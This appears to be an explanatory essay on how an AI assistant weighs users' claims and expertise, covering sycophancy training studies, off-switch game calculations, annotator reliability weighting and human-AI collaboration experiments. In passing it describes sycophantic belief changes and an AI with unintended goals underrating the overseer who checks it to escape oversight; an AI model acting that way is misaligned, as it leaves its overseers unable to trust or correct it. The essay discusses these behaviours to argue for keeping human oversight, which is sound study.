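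Asking people to rate their own expertise may not help. In *RecQuest* (2025), a paper on systems that recommend products in conversation, people who rated their expertise higher did worse on the task. One of the paper's prompts for estimating users' knowledge let the estimate rise during a conversation but never fall, so a user who began with an impressive phrase would keep the higher rating even if everything she said afterwards was wrong.

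Other researchers have tried to guard against such errors. *ExPerT* (2026) combines the text of a question with how the user typed it, and its prompt for judging the text includes safeguards against overestimating expertise. The system in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) asks the user questions and estimates her expertise separately for each query, which better suits people who are skilled at one part of a job but not another. But participants in its tests acted out assigned levels of expertise, using a list of concepts they were supposed to know, and real users' expertise may be harder to estimate.

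These systems are mainly meant to pitch an explanation at the right level. If the guess about the user's level is wrong, she gets too much or too little detail, which wastes some of her time. The guess would have to be much more accurate to help decide whether she is right about the bearing, and asking her what she heard would usually be more useful.

### Rewarding updates only when they are warranted

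Training can target both errors at once. Ma and colleagues also trained each model on examples, some rewarding it for keeping a correct answer under pressure and others for accepting evidence. On one set of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B became 47 percentage points less likely to give in to pressure and 14 points more likely to correct itself after seeing the note.

Training on the mixture failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The results were worst with Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in to pressure before the training.

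Atwell and colleagues rewarded a model for following Bayes' rule, using its own stated probabilities to decide which answers were best. The method doesn't need correct answers from outside, so it also works on questions nobody can settle. Before training, attributing an opinion to the user instead of another person multiplied Llama 3.2 1B's odds by about 3.2. Training it on its most consistent answers reduced the factor to 1.13.

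But the same training made the model much more responsive to other people's opinions, which had barely changed its odds before and nearly doubled them afterwards. The total effect of a user's opinion, compared with no opinion, therefore fell only from a factor of 3.2 to 2.2. A second method, which taught the model to prefer the more consistent of two answers, reduced it to 2.0.

Neither approach trained a model on cases where the user knows something the model can't look up. Developers could add pairs of conversations in which a user makes the same claim with the same confidence but has observed something relevant in only one of them. The reward would depend on whether the model changed its view by about the right amount in each. To judge that amount, developers would need records of how often people interpret such observations correctly.

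### What developers say about unverified claims

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude may be more forthcoming about maximum doses of a medicine if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, but it should remember that people sometimes pose as professionals to get around its safeguards.

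That guidance is mainly about whether to help. A false claim to be a doctor could lead a model to give someone dangerous information, so the possible harm matters as much as how likely the claim is to be true. If the engineer falsely says she is certified, the main danger is that the assistant will trust her diagnosis too much.

OpenAI's Model Spec deals more directly with disagreements about facts. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models not to let the phrasing of an objective question affect the facts in their answer, and not to change their position solely to agree with the user. Under this guidance, a model shouldn't give in just because a user insists, but it can still change its answer because of something the user has seen.

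Neither document specifies how much weight an unverified credential or observation should get. Anthropic's suggestion could also help the assistant decide this, by having it imagine everyone who might write "I'm a certified engineer and I heard it grinding" and estimate how many of them would have a bad bearing.

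## Setting the weight of human input in oversight

Suppose the engineer is in charge of the pump. After she tells the assistant everything she noticed, it still puts the probability of a bad bearing at 20%. She decides to shut the pump down and replace the bearing anyway. The weight of her judgment as evidence affects what the assistant should believe about the bearing, but she decides what happens to the pump because she is in charge of it.

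These questions can have different answers. The assistant can help her plan the shutdown while still telling her its estimate is 20%. Raising that estimate to match her order would be sycophancy, and she would lose her second opinion. Similarly, an apprentice who heard the grinding may have better evidence than anyone else in the building but no authority to stop the pump.

### Should the more competent party decide?

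There is a good case for making the right to decide depend on measured competence. Pilots and surgeons must pass tests before they are allowed to fly or operate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. Adults' discretion can also do harm, as it did when most bail judges performed worse than the algorithm they could overrule.

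The first objection is that a decision depends on more than facts. A shutdown loses a day's production, but a burst pump might injure someone. Reading sensor logs better than the engineer doesn't make an assistant better at weighing lost production against the risk of injury. The engineer and her employer also have to answer for the result. Another problem is that measuring competence can take years.

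A more serious problem is that the assistant would be grading the person who is supposed to check it. Suppose it diagnoses 70% of pumps correctly and, when nobody finds out the true fault, grades the engineer by whether she agrees with it. An engineer who was always right would score 70%, and one who copied its answers would score 100%. This could happen without any bad intent. An AI with goals its developers didn't intend would also have a reason to underrate its overseer, so its estimate would be least reliable when oversight mattered most.

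Much of this conflict goes away if someone other than the assistant does the measuring beforehand. Examiners test pilots without input from the aircraft. A plant can likewise decide in advance who may order a shutdown, using records that people have checked. The assistant's opinion of the engineer can then affect what it tells her and whom it asks for a second view, but not whether it follows her decision. The same applies to the toddler, because adults decided who was in charge before the car set off.

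The arrangement has a cost, because the person in charge will sometimes be less competent than the assistant.

### What deferring is worth

In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person, and it doesn't know which. It can act, do nothing, or propose the action and let her decide. Suppose the action gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 otherwise, and she judges it correctly with probability q, whether it is good or bad. The expected values are:

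acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

doing nothing: 0

asking: 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

Asking is worth 6 if she is always right and 4 if she is right 80% of the time. Asking is better than acting when q, the probability that she is right, is above 0.6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for someone who always chooses what is best for her. The robot then never does worse by letting her decide, and it does better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. The improvement is the smaller of the expected benefit from good actions (6 here) and the expected harm from bad ones (4 here), so asking a perfect judge is worth 4 more than acting. The result resembles the theorem that free information can't make a rational decision worse on average.

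In this example, if the person is right only half the time, asking her is worth 1, which is 1 less than acting without asking. Asking is worse only because she has the right to decide. If the robot treated her answer only as evidence, the answer would be useless but harmless, because the robot could listen to it and act as before.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, asking a person is better than acting alone only if her accuracy exceeds the probability that the action is good. An overconfident assistant therefore demands too much accuracy from her. Suppose the gain or loss would be 10, and the assistant puts the probability at 95% when it is really 60%. By its estimate, acting is worth 9 and asking someone who is right 80% of the time is worth 7.5. In fact, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 4. The calculation can help people decide how much oversight to provide, but an assistant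 can't safely use it to exempt itself from oversight.

Higher stakes also favour asking. If an action gains G with probability p and loses L otherwise, and acting is better than doing nothing, asking wins when

q / (1 − q) > pG / ((1 − p)L)

If an action has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, asking a person first is worthwhile when she is right at least about 66% of the time. If the loss were also 10, she would need to be right 95% of the time.

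Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model people who make mistakes, but they assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This is reasonable for carelessness but too optimistic for overconfidence, since an engineer with a wrong theory of vibration may misjudge an expensive pump as easily as a cheap one.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the deletion program was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

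| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **She has version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **She has version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If she decides using only what she knows, she should refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant first tells her which version the program was written for, and still leaves the decision to her, she can limit her approval to cases where the versions match, and the average payoff rises to 2.

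Garber and colleagues show that if two parties want the same outcome and both choose as well as possible, more communication never lowers their expected payoff. If one can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can decide alone without reducing that payoff. A plant can therefore keep the engineer in charge even when the assistant knows more, as long as the assistant can tell her what it knows.

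An operator may not learn much from a bare request for approval. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has detected a partly collapsed shelf bracket its operator can't see. She values a fast retrieval at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49, so if she takes the robot's request as routine, she will approve it.

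If she knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she knows from the same request that she should stop. In Tong's example, this understanding is worth 96 per retrieval on average, after allowing for the cost of asking and the robot's uncertainty about her priorities. An assistant that can use language can simply say that the bracket is bent.

### Weighting people's labels by their reliability

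People also oversee language models during training. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Annotators often disagree. A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one, so some developers weight each annotator's vote by their estimated reliability.

The usual method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It needs no answer key:

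1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and estimate how often each person gives each label when each answer is true.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer. Multiply the answer's base rate by the probability that each person would have given their label if it were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
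4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities instead of firm answers, until the numbers settle.

Suppose Priya, Tom and Luis each compare the same 20 pairs of answers. They all agree on 12 pairs. Luis alone disagrees on six, Priya on one and Tom on one. Priya and Tom each match the majority 95% of the time, and Luis matches it 70% of the time. If the first and second answers are equally likely to be better, and each person is equally accurate whichever one is better, the accuracy estimates settle at about 95% for Priya and Tom and 67% for Luis.

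| Who disagreed | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 99.8% |
| Luis | 6 | 99.4% |
| Priya | 1 | 67% |
| Tom | 1 | 67% |

The last three rows are all votes of two to one, but the method gives a nearly certain answer when Luis is the one who disagrees and a quite uncertain answer when either of the others does. One person can outweigh two if the difference in reliability is large enough. If Priya were right 95% of the time and her two colleagues 60%, she would have an 89% chance of being right when they both disagreed with her.

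Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the method on preference data, where annotators can prefer either answer or call a tie. The researchers estimate each annotator's reliability, drop comparisons that the method classifies as ties, and give the rest more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. If five annotators are equally reliable, a unanimous vote has an agreement score of 1 and a three-to-two vote has a score of 0.03. The formula never reduces a comparison's weight below half, so disputed comparisons still affect the model. They report better results than with standard training methods.

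### When the minority is right

The method can't tell a correct minority from a careless one, because it estimates people's accuracy from how well they agree. Suppose three engineers diagnose 100 pumps. Two of them give the same answer every time. The third disagrees about 30 pumps because she knows about a bad batch of seals, and she is right about all 100. The method will rate her colleagues as 100% accurate and her as 70% accurate, when the true figures are the reverse. Data on more pumps from the same batch would increase the statistical confidence in these wrong estimates.

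The method fails here because it assumes that people's mistakes are independent once the true answer is known. Her colleagues made the same mistake for the same reason, and the method counted their agreement as confirmation. It can therefore penalise private knowledge, as scoring people against the crowd can.

A few checked answers can prevent the error. Opening ten of the 30 disputed pumps would show that she was right about all ten. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes using 400 human labels to start the Dawid–Skene calculation for two language models that classified code comments. Checked answers are especially important with only two labellers, because their disagreements can't show which is more reliable.

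Preferences may have no correct answer to check against. Huang and colleagues assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference, although they describe it as a statistical summary rather than the only right answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions the broader assumption that combining annotators' answers recovers a true signal. Some answers express a stable preference, some a weak one that depends on the context, and some no preference at all.

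Annotators can also disagree because they have different values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists values alongside expertise, attention and consistency as ways annotators differ. If developers estimate reliability from agreement alone, an annotator with unusual values can get the same low score as one who clicks at random. Developers should therefore weight people by reliability on questions of fact, but look at who disagrees before weighting their preferences that way.

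### Ability and calibration when people have AI advice

Reliability weights determine how heavily a system weighs human input, but the outcome also depends on how people use the system's output. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. About two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs.

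Caplin and colleagues measured participants' ability and calibration separately on photographs without AI advice, then looked at how much the advice helped on the others. Ability was the share of photographs on which a participant's probability fell on the correct side of 50%, and calibration was how closely their average confidence matched that share. This is a looser standard than checking each stated probability separately, because overconfidence on some photographs can cancel underconfidence on others, but a stricter measure gave similar results.

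AI advice raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. It helped less able people more. Among people of equal ability, it helped those with better calibration more. Someone with low ability and good calibration could expect to gain nearly 10 points, while someone with high ability and poor calibration could expect less than 3. (Here "low" and "high" mean one standard deviation from the average.)

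When working alone, 79.5% of participants were overconfident. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people, yet 68% of those with AI advice did worse than they would have by always following it. More confident people lost more when the AI was right, and less confident people lost more when it was wrong. So an engineer who knows the limits of her skill may be a better overseer than a slightly more skilled colleague who doesn't.

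### Why people make too little use of AI

People who ignore good advice may overrate their own evidence or underrate the adviser's. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment meant to separate these causes. Participants could search the web while judging whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without web access, supplied a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

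In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The researchers estimated V(x), the chance that a person is right after seeing the AI's estimate x of the probability that a statement is true. Following the AI gives a max(x, 1 − x) chance of being right, so a designer can let the AI decide whenever that is higher than V(x), which it was when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from following the AI.

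A second stage with new participants tested different ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and AI worked better than giving them all to either. Once the work was divided, showing people the AI's probability made almost no difference, because they received only the statements where the AI had low confidence.

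Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how far people's answers moved in response to each kind of evidence, compared with how far they should have moved. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, and correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time.

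In an earlier study, radiologists erred mainly by giving the AI's evidence too little weight, whereas the fact-checkers erred mainly by giving their own too much. The two studies can be compared using a simple model that multiplies the log-odds from each source by a weight. Both weights should be 1 if the sources are independent and the base rate is 50%. The fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI's 0.8, while the radiologists gave their own 0.87 and the AI's 0.26.

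Suppose a person's own evidence supports a probability of 70% and the AI's supports 20%, which correctly combine to 37%. The fact-checkers' weights give 56% and the radiologists' give 59%, so both groups would wrongly favor their own evidence. But the fact-checkers would need to learn how often they are wrong, while the radiologists would need to learn how often the AI is right. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, though two studies are too few to establish this.

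The best division of work between people and AI depends on the AI, and GPT-4o is now old. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effects of using GPT-5.6 Sol, which judged 86.4% of statements correctly when it could search the web. The best division would still give people 13.9% of the statements, but this would add only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy, compared with 2.3 for GPT-4o on the same sample. If people decided every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These are predictions based on how people responded to GPT-4o's probabilities, and some of Sol's apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key.

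In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend when they reanalysed an earlier oversight experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Part of the advantage probably came from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models learn more, and it doesn't show that people can spot a model's mistakes on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

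### When AI is better with the same information

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Better Than Doctors*, reports that the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 22% of the time without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

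*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the test. The physician or AI starts with a two- or three-sentence summary, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers, but reveals only what the physician or AI asks for. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the model invents one that fits the case.

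Everyone therefore has access to the same information, and the test measures how well they seek and interpret it. Nobody can notice that a patient looks worse than an hour ago. The study is strong evidence that a physician's reading of a case file deserves less weight than the system's, but it doesn't test what a physician might observe at the bedside. The emergency physicians who knew something that their patients' risk scores left out may have learned it from such observations. The AI also depended on bedside observations, since clinicians had examined the original patients and recorded what they found.

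The totals don't show whether physicians could have corrected the AI either. In 100 of the hard cases, the AI would be wrong about 17 times. If its errors were unrelated to the physicians', a physician with references would get about six of those 17 right, but would also get about 53 of the AI's 83 correct cases wrong. Letting the physician overrule the AI every time would be a bad policy, but anyone who could recognise those six cases would benefit from using the physician's answers in them. The published accuracy rates are consistent with physicians being right in any number of the AI's 17 errors, from none to all.

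The comparison may also understate how well hospitals handle such cases. Park cites TechCrunch's objection that the physicians were generalists, while specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation didn't show whether patients would do better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where physicians will be able to observe things that aren't in a file.

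For now, it makes sense to weight a person's observations and conclusions separately. As AI gets better at interpreting shared evidence, a conclusion like "I think it's the bearing" deserves less weight from someone who has only read the logs, but an observation like "the housing is hot on the left side" remains just as valuable. A patient's choice between a risky operation and a shorter life is a matter of preference, not diagnosis, so greater diagnostic accuracy doesn't give an AI the right to make it.

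### A procedure for the plant

The plant first decides who may approve repairs, who may order a shutdown and who settles disputes. It writes this down before any dispute arises, and the assistant can't change these rules.

For each pump, the assistant then logs the independent judgments and outcomes needed to test whether the engineer adds information. Oversight requires a few more entries:

- the likelihood ratio it gave her statement, and the records it used to choose that figure
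- what it told her, and whether she had already given her opinion
- who made the final decision, and whether it went against the assistant's advice
- the reason she gave, including "I can't explain it"
- which version of the assistant was running

It saves these entries before anyone knows the outcome. The engineer can see them and add corrections, but neither she nor the assistant can delete the originals.

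The assistant asks the principal for reasons when those reasons could change what someone does. That usually means asking before a day-long shutdown but not before a quick look inside the housing. It should also ask in a few randomly chosen cases where it and the principal agree, because otherwise nobody would notice a mistake they share.

She doesn't need a good explanation before she decides. The assistant can track how often she is right when she says "I can't explain it", just as it can when she says "pretty sure". If her unexplained overrides are right 70% of the time, the assistant should take the next one seriously.

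If the assistant and its principal still disagree after quick checks, and a mistake would be dangerous or hard to undo, the assistant takes the dispute to the person the plant has named. That person should form an opinion from the evidence before seeing either conclusion, then read the case for each. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong, though it didn't improve their accuracy overall. Looking for more information isn't always enough, since people in another experiment became more confident in the model's answers after doing online research, even when the answers were wrong.

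If she orders the assistant to stop, however, it should obey first and argue afterwards, even if it gives her diagnosis little weight. Stopping suddenly can be dangerous, for example if the pump cools a reactor, so the plant needs to specify in advance how to stop safely.

Someone other than the assistant audits the weights, perhaps twice a year. The auditor recalculates them from the log, using a fixed formula that pulls the weights of people with short records toward the average, and investigates any that don't match. Something has gone wrong if the assistant lowered an engineer's weight after she overruled it and turned out to be right.

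The auditor also compares the weights with outcomes. Suppose that in 30 disputes the assistant gave engineers' diagnoses an average probability of 25% after hearing their views. About seven or eight should have been right. If 14 were, the assistant is probably giving engineers too little weight, because 14 or more would be right less than 1% of the time if each diagnosis had a 25% chance. If only two were right, it is probably giving them too much. Disputes with any one engineer build up slowly, so the first audits will have to pool disputes from all engineers.

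Pooling could hide an engineer who is right when everyone else is wrong, so the auditor should have someone open a few pumps where one engineer disagreed with both her colleagues and the assistant, including pumps the plant would otherwise leave alone.
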